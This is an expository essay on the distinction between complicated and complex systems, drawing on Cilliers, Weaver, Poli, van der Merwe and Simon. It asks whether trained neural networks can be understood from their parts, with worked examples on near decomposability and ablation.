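# Complicated and Complex Systems, and Whether They Can Be Understood from Their Parts

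## What "complicated" and "complex" mean

In everyday English, "complicated" and "complex" mean nearly the same thing, but researchers who study systems distinguish between them. A complicated system has many parts, but a person can work out its behaviour from those parts and the fixed relations between them. A complex system's behaviour depends on interactions that studying the parts separately does not reveal. An airliner is the usual example of a complicated system, while brains, languages and economies are the usual examples of complex ones. The difference affects how well a standard method of science and engineering works. Researchers using this method take a thing apart, study the pieces and put the findings together. The method works well on an airliner, but it is much less clear how well it works on a brain. Researchers now ask the same question about artificial neural networks, the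 trained programs behind today's AI systems.

The most quoted version of the distinction comes from Paul Cilliers (1956–2011), a South African philosopher. He worked as an electrical engineer before he turned to philosophy, according to *Modesty is a Virtue*, a tribute by his former student Human. In *What Can We Learn From a Theory of Complexity?* (2000), Cilliers wrote that a jumbo jet is complicated and a mayonnaise is complex.

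He didn't explain the mayonnaise example, but it is a good one. Mechanics can take a jumbo jet apart, test each part on a bench, and reassemble the same aircraft. Mayonnaise starts as egg yolk, oil and a little vinegar, none of them stiff. When a cook whisks the oil in slowly, it breaks into tiny droplets, which the yolk coats and which become so crowded that they hold one another in place. Nobody can unmix the result or would guess its texture from the separate ingredients. If the cook adds the oil too fast, the same ingredients make a greasy liquid.

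In *Rules and Complex Systems*, Cilliers defines a complicated thing as one in which the relations between components are "fixed and clearly defined", however many components there are. An analyst can therefore take it apart and put it back together. A complex thing is made up of a large number of dynamic, nonlinear interactions. Taking it apart breaks those interactions, and the characteristics that made it interesting are lost. The number of parts therefore doesn't determine whether a thing is complicated or complex. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (2019) points out that steam and ice consist of identical water molecules and differ because the molecules interact differently.

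### Systems, interactions and feedback

A system is a set of parts that affect one another and together do something. Bicycle parts form a system when they are assembled into a bicycle, but not when they lie in a heap. A part is any piece an observer chooses to treat as a unit, such as the chain or a single link of it. Cilliers (2005), in *Complexity, Deconstruction and Relativism*, listed among the characteristics of a complex system that it can be described in more than one way, and that different descriptions divide it differently. For example, an accountant divides a hospital into departments with budgets, while someone tracing an infection divides it into people and the rooms they share.

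Two parts interact when the behaviour of one changes the behaviour of the other. The interaction between two gears in a gearbox stays the same because their teeth fix the ratio. The interaction between two colleagues changes over time because each conversation affects the next. Cilliers meant this changing kind when he called interactions dynamic.

A system is nonlinear when the effect of combined causes differs from the sum of their separate effects. If *f*(*x*) is a system's response to a cause *x*, the system is linear when *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) for any two causes. A grocery bill is linear because bread and milk together cost the price of the bread plus the price of the milk. Road traffic is nonlinear because a hundred extra cars make no difference to a motorway at dawn but can bring it to a halt at rush hour. Cilliers observed that in an organisation, a casual remark may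 change everything, while a grand five-year plan may turn out to have meant nothing.

Nonlinearity makes a system harder to analyse. An investigator can study each cause in a linear system alone and add the results. In a nonlinear system, a factor that seems negligible by itself may be decisive in combination with others, so the investigator never knows whether it was safe to leave it out. Cilliers concluded from this that a complete model could leave nothing out, so it would be no simpler than the system and about as hard to understand. He still thought partial models were useful, provided that people remember what the models omit.

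Feedback occurs when the effect of a part travels back, directly or through other parts, and changes what that part does next. With a household thermostat, the heater warms the room, the warmth causes the heater to switch off, and the temperature settles. Feedback can also amplify, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the hum grows into a shriek. If the feedback is delayed, the system can swing back and forth. *Dancing With Systems* (Meadows, 2004) gives an example from Dartmouth College, which removed the thermostats from individual rooms and gave temperature control to a central computer. Meadows, who had an office there, now had to telephone an office across campus, which took hours or days to respond and often overcorrected, so she had to telephone again. Room temperatures swung more widely than before. The delay in the loop can cause these swings even when the radiators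 and the computer work properly, so inspecting each device on its own would miss the cause.

Cilliers listed seven characteristics of complex systems in 2000 and twelve in 2005. The lists contain these ideas and several more. Complex systems are open: they exchange energy or information with their surroundings, so it is hard to say where they end. Their history affects what they do now and is not stored in any single place. They reorganise themselves without an outside agent. Cilliers offered this as a description and declined to call it a definition. He also insisted that complex systems are not chaotic, since a language, for example, changes constantly yet has a robust structure.

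### From Weaver's three classes to Poli's rule

The distinction is older than the terms "complicated" and "complex". In *Science and Complexity*, Weaver (1948) sorted scientific problems into three classes and used billiards to explain two of them. The path of one ball across the table is a problem of simplicity, with two variables, position and time, and physicists had mastered such problems by 1900. Calculating the paths of two or three balls is harder, and with ten or fifteen it becomes unmanageable, though only because of the labour involved.

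Weaver then imagined a huge table with millions of balls, which makes the problem easier again. Nobody can follow a particular ball, but statistical methods can accurately answer questions about averages, such as how many balls strike a stretch of rail each second. He called this disorganized complexity. The method works only if the motion is disordered. If someone set all the balls rolling in parallel lines, they would never collide and the averages would be useless. Life insurers use the same mathematics to estimate how many customers will die in a given period, even though they can't predict when a particular customer will die.

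Weaver placed organized complexity between these classes. Its problems involve a sizable number of factors that are "interrelated into an organic whole". His examples include the price of wheat, the workings of a gene and the behaviour of a labour union. There are too many factors to analyse two at a time, and they are too closely connected for averages to describe them. He thought science would have to learn to handle such problems within fifty years, and he hoped that electronic computers and teams from many disciplines would make this possible.

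Weaver's crowded table also shows a limit to Cilliers's claim about models. The balls collide nonlinearly and in enormous numbers, yet a few averages usefully describe the whole. Large numbers and nonlinearity therefore do not rule out a short description. Giving one becomes difficult when the interactions are also organised.

Weaver did not distinguish between the two words. He called the factors behind the wheat price "interrelated in a complicated" fashion, and his three classes have no obvious place for an airliner, which has many organised and well-understood parts. Fifty years after Weaver's essay, Cilliers distinguished complicated from complex at the start of *Complexity and Postmodernism* (1998). Spurrett (1999), in *A Review Article* on the book, agreed that a thing can have very many parts without being complex.

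Researchers never agreed on a full definition of a complex system. Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011), in *What is a complex system?*, reviewed the attempts and found no concise definition that all disciplines accept. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) says there is still no standard definition, and places complex systems between a mechanical clock and a rolling die, which is close to Weaver's classification. Some writers call a system complex if it shows emergence, meaning that the whole behaves in ways its parts do not show alone. *Emergence* (2025) attributes this view to John Holland, who studied systems governed by simple rules.

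Poli's *A Note on the Difference Between Complicated and Complex Social Systems* (2013) proposes a practical way to tell complicated problems from complex ones, which he calls "possibly the golden rule." A leaking pipe and a congested city illustrate his points.

- **Causes.** In a complicated system an investigator can pick out each cause individually, as a plumber finds the joint that leaks. Congestion comes from a network of causes (where people live, when schools open, what a bus costs) that act on one another.
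- **Repair.** People can fix a complicated system piece by piece. They have to address a complex one as a whole, because a change to one junction moves the queue to the next.
- **Response.** A complicated system gives an output in proportion to the input. In a complex system a small input may have a disproportionate effect: one stalled van can block a district.
- **Solutions.** A mended joint stays mended. A widened road attracts new drivers, and the city must deal with the problem again in another form.

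Poli concludes that people can control a complicated system but can only influence a complex one, or "dance with" it, a phrase he took from Meadows.

Proportionate response is the weakest of the four tests. Spurrett offered a laptop as a clear case of a merely complicated machine, yet one wrong character can stop a program from running. A programmer can trace that failure to a line of code and a fixed rule about how the computer reads it, which suggests that Poli's rule depends mostly on separable causes and piecemeal repair. Poli held that complicated and complex systems differ in type, not in degree, while Cilliers found the distinction useful in theory but conceded that it is "not always maintainable in practice".

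### What a neural network is

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its basic unit is the neuron, which is loosely modelled on a nerve cell. A neuron receives several numbers, multiplies each by a value called a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. In a network that classifies photographs, the input is the brightness of each pixel, and the output is a score for "cat" or "dog". In a language model, the input is text, and the output is a score for every word or fragment that might come next. The network applies the same weights to every input, but the activations change with the input.

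Even a single neuron can be nonlinear. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, each with weight 1, a constant of −1, and a function that replaces any negative total with zero. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the total and the activation are both 0. If both inputs are 1, the total is 1 and the neuron becomes active, so the inputs together have an effect that neither has alone. Large networks contain millions of such units, arranged in layers.

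A program sets the weights through training, usually starting from random values. It feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired output, calculates how a slight change to each weight would alter the error, and adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the error. It repeats this a vast number of times. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary software, because developers design the rules of training but not the particular behaviours that result.

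Anyone who has a copy of a neural network can print every weight and, given enough time, recompute any output by hand. That gives them complete knowledge of the parts and their connections, but not what most people mean by knowing how a thing works. The printout does not show which groups of neurons respond to a face or a past tense, or why one sentence led to a wrong answer. Similarly, a full record of a city's phone calls would contain traces of its friendships and business deals, but a person reading it line by line would find few of them. A network is called opaque when a person cannot grasp the steps or structure behind its output, and it can be opaque even to people who have every number in it.

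An early experiment shows the difficulty. In the 1980s, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to turn English verbs into their past tense. According to Spurrett's retelling of Cilliers's book, such a network could handle verbs it had not been trained on, but analysis of its weights found no rules of grammar. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that grammatical rules describe the performance from outside. This was one small network, and failing to find structure is weak evidence that none exists. In 2020, *Zoom In* proposed seriously studying single neurons and even single weights, and spending thousands of hours tracing their connections. More recently, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reported neurons that correspond to natural concepts in networks whose training had removed most of the connections, whereas a neuron in an ordinary network may connect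 to thousands of others.

### Interpretability and explainability

Writers on AI often use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, but the terms can distinguish two different things. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model's internal parts produce its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reach that understanding of a trained network by finding its parts and what they do. Explainability concerns whether the account a person receives lets them understand the reasons for an output.

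Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by adding points for income and subtracting points for debt. This model is interpretable, because a clerk can see from the sum why an applicant was refused. If the bank replaces it with a large neural network, a second program can vary the inputs and record how the score changes, and the bank can use the results to tell an applicant that debt counted most against them. This is a post hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it for a finished model. The bank can give this explanation even though none of its staff have followed what happened inside the network, and the explanation may be wrong about what happened there.

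A trained network is hard to classify under the definitions above. It fits Cilliers's description of complicated things because, once training ends, its weights are fixed and every relation between its neurons is exactly specified. But its neurons also interact nonlinearly and in great numbers, which is how he described complex things. In 2000 he saw no reason why people could not reduce the networks then in practical use to a system of rules, though the work might be tedious. Whether that holds for a network with billions of weights depends on when knowing the parts of a system gives understanding of the whole, a question that applies equally to aircraft and brains.

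## Whether the difference is one of kind or of degree

If complicated and complex systems differ in kind, someone who wants to explain a neural network can first find out which kind it is and then choose a method. If they differ only in degree, classifying the network matters less than knowing how much studying its parts can explain. Poli argued in 2013 that the difference is one of kind, and two recent papers on AI policy also favour this view. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes a complex system as "different in kind, not degree". *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) uses almost the same words, and gives an aircraft engine and a tax code as examples of merely complicated systems.

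### Poli's case for two kinds

According to Poli, a system can be understood by dividing it into parts (structural analysis) or by looking at what it does (functional analysis). The two analyses match only if each part has one function and each function belongs to one part, which he thought was very rare. For example, the tongue is used for both tasting and speaking, and blind people can read with their fingertips instead of their eyes. In Poli's view, people understand complicated systems mainly through their structure and complex ones mainly through their functions.

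Poli added that a system has a definite number of parts but a potentially unlimited number of functions, which people can limit only by closing the system off or controlling what it interacts with. He inferred that more data and better theories will never turn a complex system into a complicated one. Every model of a complex system is incomplete, even in principle, and diverges from it over time. He attributed this to the creativity of complex systems, by which he meant their capacity to learn, change and come to see their situation in a new way. All living, psychological and social systems have this capacity, so he considered complex systems the normal case and complicated ones rare.

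A system can still be both complicated and complex, because each depends on different properties. A hospital, for example, has complicated equipment such as boilers, which an engineer can repair, but it is also complex because its staff have disagreements that no manager can settle permanently.

Louie and Poli (2017), in *Complex Systems*, stated the claim formally. They call a system simple if it can be represented by a fixed set of states and a law for moving between them. They call a natural system complex if its mathematical models do not have this form. Complex systems contain closed loops of causes in which, roughly, what a system produces also helps to produce the system, as when a cell makes the enzymes that keep it alive. A simple model can imitate such a system only locally and for a time.

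Poli's points about structure and function do not separate organisms from machines very well. An airliner is the standard example of a complicated system, yet its wing does two jobs, providing lift and holding fuel. A laptop's functions are open-ended because it can run programs that nobody has written yet, but engineers know exactly how its circuits work. They can predict what it will do with the program it is running without listing every possible program. Poli's argument therefore rests mostly on creativity. For the full case that no model could capture creativity, Poli referred readers to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen.

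In *General complexity*, Woermann, Human and Preiser borrowed Poli's phrase about a difference in type but applied it to two ways of thinking about complexity. Researchers who think in the restricted way treat complexity as a problem that enough effort will overcome, while those who think in the general way treat it as a fact about the world that limits every model. The three philosophers still thought that a few systems are complicated rather than complex.

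They borrowed this pair from the French thinker Edgar Morin, whose own view implies that there is only one kind of system. In *Restricted Complexity, General Complexity*, a 2005 talk, he held that any system is complex by its own nature, starting with the water molecule, which has properties that neither hydrogen nor oxygen has alone. He added that a whole can also be less than the sum of its parts. For example, each cell in a body contains all of the body's genes but uses only a small share of them.

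### Van der Merwe's argument against two kinds

In *Collapsing the Complicated/Complex Distinction*, van der Merwe (2023) separated two readings of the distinction. On the ontological reading, the world contains two types of system, whatever anyone knows about them. On the epistemic reading, the labels describe which models work. A system is complicated if the models that predict it successfully treat it as reducible to rules or simpler parts, and complex if the successful models treat it as irreducible. Van der Merwe accepted the epistemic reading and argued only against the ontological one.

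He first argues that if a sharp boundary separates the two types of system, its defenders should be able to say where it lies. Most researchers count the weather as complex because it is open to its surroundings and hard to predict exactly, even though it is not alive. Some software also adapts and copies itself without being alive. These examples count against placing the boundary between living and non-living things, as some do. Embryos and species also develop gradually, and biologists have found no moment at which a merely complicated thing becomes a complex one.

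Other defenders put the boundary between physical systems on one side and minds and societies on the other. Van der Merwe answered with a car, one of Cilliers's examples of a complicated thing. Its body rusts, its tyres wear down, and its surface reacts with the air in ways that nobody can predict exactly. He concluded that, on close inspection, the car is an open system that changes with its environment and is therefore minimally complex. He made the same claim about a water molecule, citing its viscosity. That example fails as it stands, because viscosity is a property of liquid water, not of a single molecule.

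The biologist Stuart Kauffman offered a more careful version of the physical boundary. The universe has already made every type of stable atom, but it has made only a tiny fraction of the possible proteins and organisms and will never make them all. Kauffman concluded that physicists can list a system's possible states in advance and biologists cannot. Van der Merwe replied with the philosopher Sandra Mitchell's argument that laws in both physics and biology hold only under certain conditions, and that they differ in how stable those conditions are, which is a matter of degree. He also objected that Kauffman treated Newton's mechanics as if it were all of physics.

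Van der Merwe concluded that the boundary is vague and that complexity is a matter of degree. He also argued that, since a closer look always reveals more complexity, systems are complex at every level, at least down to the quantum level, on which he took no position.

One of the three objections Van der Merwe considered is that everything is complicated, rather than complex, all the way down. He answered that anyone who holds this view would have to reduce a brain or an economy to simple rules, which nobody has done. He pointed to a study of the rat brain in which Larry Swanson and colleagues grouped 244 regions into a hierarchy, with 60 subsystems at the bottom and four at the top. The subsystems become simpler further down, but Van der Merwe expected more complexity below the lowest level. His answer is one-sided, because nobody has proved that such a reduction is impossible either.

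An anonymous reviewer objected that van der Merwe was mistaking current science for the world itself, the same mistake van der Merwe had criticized in Cilliers and Kauffman. He replied that his claim was modest, based on many cases and open to revision.

The remaining objection is that a car might be complicated from one perspective, as an assembly of gears and valves, and complex from another, as a mass of reacting molecules. Van der Merwe thought this absurd, because the car would then change its nature whenever someone picked up a microscope and change back when they put it down. But a car can be both at once, whoever is looking, just as a tabletop can be smooth at the scale of a hand and rough at a microscopic scale.

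A distinction can hold even when its boundary is vague. Noon differs from midnight, though no particular minute separates day from night. If van der Merwe is right that the boundary between complicated and complex systems is vague, he has refuted the claim that nothing lies between them, but not the distinction itself. A car may still contain so little complexity that a mechanic can safely ignore it. He also tested only two places for the boundary, neither of them Poli's line between structure and function, though he said he suspected others would fail too.

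### Cilliers's concession

More than twenty years earlier, Cilliers had written in *Rules and Complex Systems* that complex things have emergent properties and complicated things do not, and that nobody would fly in a jumbo jet with emergent properties. Some readers had the opposite worry, that emergence was mystical. To reassure them, he considered renaming emergent properties "relational properties", which arise from too many nonlinear interactions for anyone to keep track of.

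Cilliers saw that if only ordinary physical causes are at work, then rules should in principle describe every small interaction, and "therefore, at bottom, everything is only complicated." He accepted this but kept the distinction as a tool of analysis. By 2000, then, he no longer fully held the ontological position that van der Merwe later attributed to him. Both men found only one kind of system at the level of the smallest interactions, but van der Merwe called it complex and Cilliers called it complicated, so examining that level evidently doesn't settle which word to use.

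Cilliers kept the distinction between rules and relationships. John Holland had argued that neural networks follow rules because they depend on Hebb's rule, by which the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together. Cilliers replied that this is not a rule in the relevant sense. A useful rule covers many cases and is simpler than the thing it describes. Hebb's principle works the same way in the part of the brain that controls movement and the part that handles vision, so it does not explain how seeing differs from moving. The training procedure for a modern network has the same limitation, since it can be identical for a network that sorts photographs and one that translates French.

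However, he sided with Holland about finished networks. Every network then in practical use had a specific function, clear limits, and specific inputs and outputs, so he thought people could reduce it to rules. He made an exception for large recurrent networks, in which signals travel in loops. These could serve as general models of complex systems, but he knew of no practical use for them. Van Der Merwe (2021), in *On Paul Cilliers' Approach to Complexity*, found a dilemma in Cilliers recommending neural networks as the best models of complex systems while holding that every model depends on a point of view and leaves something out.

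Networks have changed so much since 2000 that little remains of the specific function and clear limits on which Cilliers based his judgement. The largest have hundreds of billions of weights. A single language model translates, writes programs and answers legal questions, and its users keep finding tasks that its developers never listed. It produces text one fragment at a time, and each fragment becomes part of the input for the next. Companies also connect these models to search engines and other software, so their inputs can come from almost anywhere.

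In one sense, reducing a network to rules is still easy, because its fixed weights and the arithmetic that uses them are a complete set of rules. But these rules don't meet Cilliers's own test, because they are no simpler than the network. Researchers have to examine particular networks to find out whether shorter rules exist.

### Five criteria and four hard cases

Writers on complexity have proposed several marks of a complex system, including the number of parts, unpredictability, openness, incompressibility and adaptation. The number of parts is the easiest to dismiss. Stephens (2015), in *What Isn't Complexity?*, pointed out that if many parts and nonlinear interactions were enough, basically everything would be complex. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) still classifies systems by size, from small to "giant", but also by the diversity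 of their parts and the intricacy of their relations. Stephens recommended starting with cases that everyone agrees on, but disputed cases are more useful for testing a criterion.

A double pendulum is a rod hanging from the end of another rod. Two angles and two speeds describe its state completely, and a physics student can write down its equations. Yet when it swings widely, two almost identical starting states soon lead to quite different motions. A small initial error *δ*₀ grows roughly as *δ*(*t*) = *δ*₀e^(*λt*), where *λ* is the rate of growth. A forecast that can tolerate an error of up to Δ is therefore useful for a time *T* = (1/*λ*) ln(Δ/*δ*₀).

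Suppose errors grow tenfold every second and an error of ten degrees is acceptable. Measuring the starting angles to a hundredth of a degree then gives three seconds of useful forecast, and measuring them ten times more precisely adds only one second. With gentle swings, errors grow far more slowly, so the forecast lasts much longer.

The pendulum is hard to predict, but its behaviour follows from two rods, two joints and gravity, so unpredictability alone does not make a system complex. Poli's golden rule classes disproportionate effects as complex, but in a note he described the machinery behind chaos as mechanical.

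Chess is a test case for incompressibility, the idea that nobody can shorten the description of a complex system without losing something important. Cilliers classed chess as complicated because a few unchanging rules cover every possible game. Those rules determine which moves are legal, but knowing them isn't enough to decide whether to give up a bishop. Beginners learn to count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine, and to compare the totals. This works fairly well when one side is far ahead, but it is useless when a lone pawn is about to give checkmate, because the value of a piece depends on where the others stand. Chess is complicated for an arbiter checking legal moves and much closer to complex for a player choosing the best one.

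Stephens noted another problem with incompressibility. On a strict measure of this sort, a random string of digits is maximally complex, which is not what anyone means by the word. Ladyman and colleagues preferred a measure called statistical complexity, the amount of information about a system's past needed to predict its future as well as possible. A series of fair coin tosses scores zero because earlier tosses don't help to predict later ones. Other researchers measure how hard a thing is to describe or create, and according to *Emergence* there is no agreed universal measure. Anyone who says that complexity is a matter of degree therefore has to specify which measure they are using.

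The weather has vast numbers of interacting parts, takes in energy from the sun, and cannot be forecast in detail more than a couple of weeks ahead, but it does not learn. If complexity required creativity, as Poli argued, the weather would count as complicated rather than complex, like an airliner. *Measuring complexity* (2019) avoids this result by separating features that all complex systems share from features found only in living or functional ones. Adaptation is in the second group, so a system can be complex without adapting.

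Openness is a poor test for a different reason, which is that no system is completely closed. Van der Merwe quoted a remark by James Ladyman and Karoline Wiesner that physicists can treat a gas in a container as closed, even though gravity links it to the rest of the universe, because the effect is so small. A system is called closed, then, when outside influences are small enough to ignore for the purpose at hand. Cilliers similarly observed that people choose a framework to suit the aims of their description.

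Cilliers also counted snowflakes among complicated things, along with cars and computers. A finished snowflake fits that description because it is a fixed lattice of molecules. But a growing one has three characteristics from his own list for complex systems. It is open to the air around it. It has feedback, because a tip that sticks out collects more vapour and grows faster. It also has a history, because its final shape depends on the temperature and humidity it passed through on the way down. The way water molecules bond explains why a snowflake has six arms, but to explain the exact pattern of branches, a researcher would need to know its path through the cloud.

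### A label relative to a question, a set of parts and a tolerance

The hard cases stop being puzzling if "complicated" and "complex" describe a system only relative to three choices: the question someone asks about it, the parts they divide it into, and the error they can accept. On this view, a system is complicated if its parts and their fixed relations are enough to answer the question within that error. It is complex if interactions that can't be found by studying the parts separately change the answer by more than that error. Two people can therefore classify a snowflake differently and both be right if one is asking about its six arms and the other about its branches.

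Kaneko (2026), in *Complex versus Complicated Systems Biology, Universality versus Detailed Modelling*, reached a similar position with different definitions. Kaneko calls a system complex if it has an intricate internal order, and complicated if it lacks that order and takes many details to describe. Living things probably have both aspects. Biologists looking for universal behaviour study the complex aspect, while those designing a medicine for a particular case must study the complicated details.

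The investigator chooses what to predict, from which parts and how precisely, but does not decide whether the prediction succeeds. If an engineer predicts a footbridge's sway to the nearest centimetre from tests on its separate beams, the actual sway will either match the prediction to that precision or not. This view keeps what is right in van der Merwe's argument, since a looser tolerance makes more systems count as complicated and there is no natural place to stop. It also leaves room for Poli's view, because for some questions, such as what a society will value in a hundred years, perhaps no list of parts would be enough to predict the answer within any useful tolerance.

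The choice of parts matters especially for AI. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* calls AI systems in real-world use more than complicated, and attributes complexity to the interactions of varied actors outside the neural network who adapt to their incentives. To find out why an image classifier misread one X-ray, a researcher can treat its neurons as the parts and hold its weights fixed. But to estimate how many tumours the classifier will help to catch next year, a hospital manager has to include the radiologists, who may check its answers less carefully as they come to trust it.

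## Decomposability: when a system can be studied part by part

An engineer who predicts a footbridge's sway from tests on separate beams assumes that joining the beams will not change them in ways the tests missed. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American social scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence, worked out conditions under which such an assumption is safe. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) uses "complex" for any system with many parts that interact in a nonsimple way, so its examples include machines that Cilliers would have called complicated. Simon thought such a system is more than the sum of its parts only in the practical sense that someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction may still struggle to infer what the whole will do. People often manage it anyway, and Simon thought this was because most of these systems are hierarchies.

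### Hierarchies and the two watchmakers

Simon used "hierarchy" to mean a system made of subsystems, which are made of smaller subsystems, and so on down to some lowest level. A hierarchy in this sense doesn't need anyone in charge. For example, a body has organs, which have tissues, which have cells, and a book has chapters, which have paragraphs, which have sentences. Hierarchies differ in their span, the number of subsystems at each level. A diamond is a very flat hierarchy because the level directly below the whole crystal consists of a huge number of carbon atoms.

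Simon used a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why hierarchies are so common. Their watches have about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them while they work. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he answers a call, he loses only the unit he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

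If the chance of an interruption while adding any one part is *p* = 0.01, the chance of adding *n* parts without interruption is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Hora therefore completes a ten-part unit in about 90% of his attempts, while Tempus completes a watch in only about 43 attempts out of a million. Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly, and he loses about 20 times as much work at each interruption (100 parts against five). But Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch: 100 small units, ten larger ones and the watch itself. Simon multiplied 20,000 by 20 and divided by 111 to estimate how many times as long Tempus takes to make a watch, and rounded the result, about 3,600, to 4,000.

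The exact figure is about half that. To finish an assembly of *n* parts, a watchmaker must on average try to add a part this many times:

*N* = ((1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1) / *p*

For Tempus, *N* is about 2.3 million. For Hora it is 10.6 per unit, or about 1,170 for all 111 units, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon's estimate was too high because he counted the five parts that Hora loses in an interrupted attempt, although most of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten. Hora's advantage depends on how often the telephone rings. If *p* is 0.001, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long. If nobody calls, Tempus is slightly faster, because he makes 1,000 additions and Hora makes 1,110.

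Simon's general lesson was that complex forms evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms on the way, though he did not offer these numbers as an estimate for living things. The process needs no designer, because stable combinations last long enough to become building blocks. In *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, Povich and Craver discuss the objection that watches do not reproduce and that evolution does not assemble organisms one component after another. They reply that Simon's main point survives, since a system of fairly independent parts is more stable because one part can fail or be repaired without upsetting the rest. The philosopher Johannes Lenhard has criticized the watchmaker picture on different grounds, based on what happens to modules in large computer models.

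Simon also used the example of a safe to show how independent parts make a problem easier to solve. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. But if the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve one dial at a time and needs only about 500 attempts, because the numbers of trials for the dials add up instead of multiplying. A scientist who can test the parts of a system separately has the same advantage.

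### Nearly decomposable systems

In a very thin gas, the molecules affect one another so little that a physicist can treat each one as independent. Simon called such a system decomposable. In a denser gas, the interactions between molecules are still weak but no longer negligible, and he called systems of this kind nearly decomposable. He stated two propositions about them:

- In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others.
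- In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way, for example through their average.

His illustration was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles do not. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will have almost the same temperature after several hours, while the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building will have nearly the same temperature.

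The smallest version of this building has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Heat flows through each partition at a rate *k* = 1 per hour for each degree of difference. It flows through the wall between the rooms at a rate *ε* = 0.01, and only between cubicles that face each other. The rates form a matrix:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
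| **B1** | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The large numbers lie in two square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and everything outside the blocks is small or zero. Simon called a matrix with this pattern nearly decomposable. If *a*₁, *a*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the four temperatures, the first changes according to

d*a*₁/d*t* = *k*(*a*₂ − *a*₁) + *ε*(*b*₁ − *a*₁)

and the other three follow the same pattern. Averaging the equations for the two cubicles in a room cancels the terms with *k*, because whatever heat one cubicle loses through the partition, the other gains. The difference between the two room averages therefore shrinks at a rate of 2*ε*. Differences within a room shrink at a rate of 2*k*, or slightly faster (up to 2*k* + 2*ε*) if the warm cubicle of one room faces the cool cubicle of the other. Anything that decays at a rate *r* halves every (ln 2)/*r*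 hours. Differences within a room thus halve about every 21 minutes, while the difference between the rooms takes about 35 hours to halve.

Suppose the cubicles in room A start at 26 and 18 degrees, and those in room B at 18 and 10. After two hours, room A's cubicles are at 21.9 and 21.8 degrees, and room B's are at 14.2 and 14.1. Someone who ignored room B would predict both of room A's temperatures to within 0.2 degrees, as the first proposition implies. After 35 hours, however, the rooms are at about 20 and 16 degrees, and that person would still expect 22 in room A. To correct the prediction, they need only room B's average temperature, because swapping the starting temperatures of its two cubicles would never change any temperature in room A by more than 0.02 degrees. One thermometer per room is therefore enough, as the second proposition implies.

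If *ε* rises to 1, the wall between the rooms conducts as well as the partitions do. Differences between the rooms then halve every 21 minutes, as fast as differences within them, so neither room has time to settle by itself. Grouping A1 with B1 makes as much sense as grouping A1 with A2. The building still has four cubicles described by four simple linear equations, but the rooms are no longer meaningful parts. A system can therefore be easy to calculate from one set of parts even when another set is useless for understanding it.

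Near decomposability is a matter of degree, and Simon noted that the number of systems that qualify depends on how good an approximation people demand. Almost no conceivable system would qualify, he observed, because a matrix of randomly chosen numbers has no blocks. But he thought such systems were common in nature. The atoms in a molecule hold one another much more tightly than they hold neighboring molecules, and most employees deal regularly with only a few colleagues. In an economy, the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other prices and some overall averages, though Simon admitted that consumers are an exception because they have strong links to almost every industry. His "empty world hypothesis" was that most things are only weakly connected to most other things, so a tolerable description can leave out nearly all the possible interactions.

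Simon saw that the world might look hierarchical partly because people understand only the hierarchical portion of it. Important systems without hierarchy, if they exist, might take more memory and calculation to describe than people have, so scientists might largely fail to notice or understand them. He thought the watchmaker argument gave an independent reason to expect hierarchies, but left open whether it was the whole explanation. Povich and Craver point out that some mechanisms lack intermediate levels. A regular network of simple nodes, for example, may contain nothing between the single node and the whole network that works as a part.

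### What removing one part at a time can miss

Nobody can read a matrix of heat flows off a brain or an unfamiliar machine. Investigators often use ablation instead, which means removing or silencing a part to see what changes. Whether the results add up depends on how the parts interact. Let *v* be the system's performance with certain parts present. For two parts A and B, the interaction effect is

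*I* = *v*(AB) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(none)

A building's water supply shows the possibilities. Performance is 1 when the full flow arrives and 0 when nothing does.

| Arrangement | *v*(AB) | *v*(A) | *v*(B) | *v*(none) | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pumps that each supply half the flow | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A pump and the only motor that can drive it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Two pumps that can each supply the full flow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

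In the last arrangement, each pump is a backup for the other. If a technician removes either pump alone, the flow does not change, because the other pump takes over. Someone who added up these two results would conclude that the building does not need pumps, but removing both stops the flow. With the pump and its motor, adding up the results overstates the loss. Removing either one stops the flow completely, so the two losses add up to twice the original flow.

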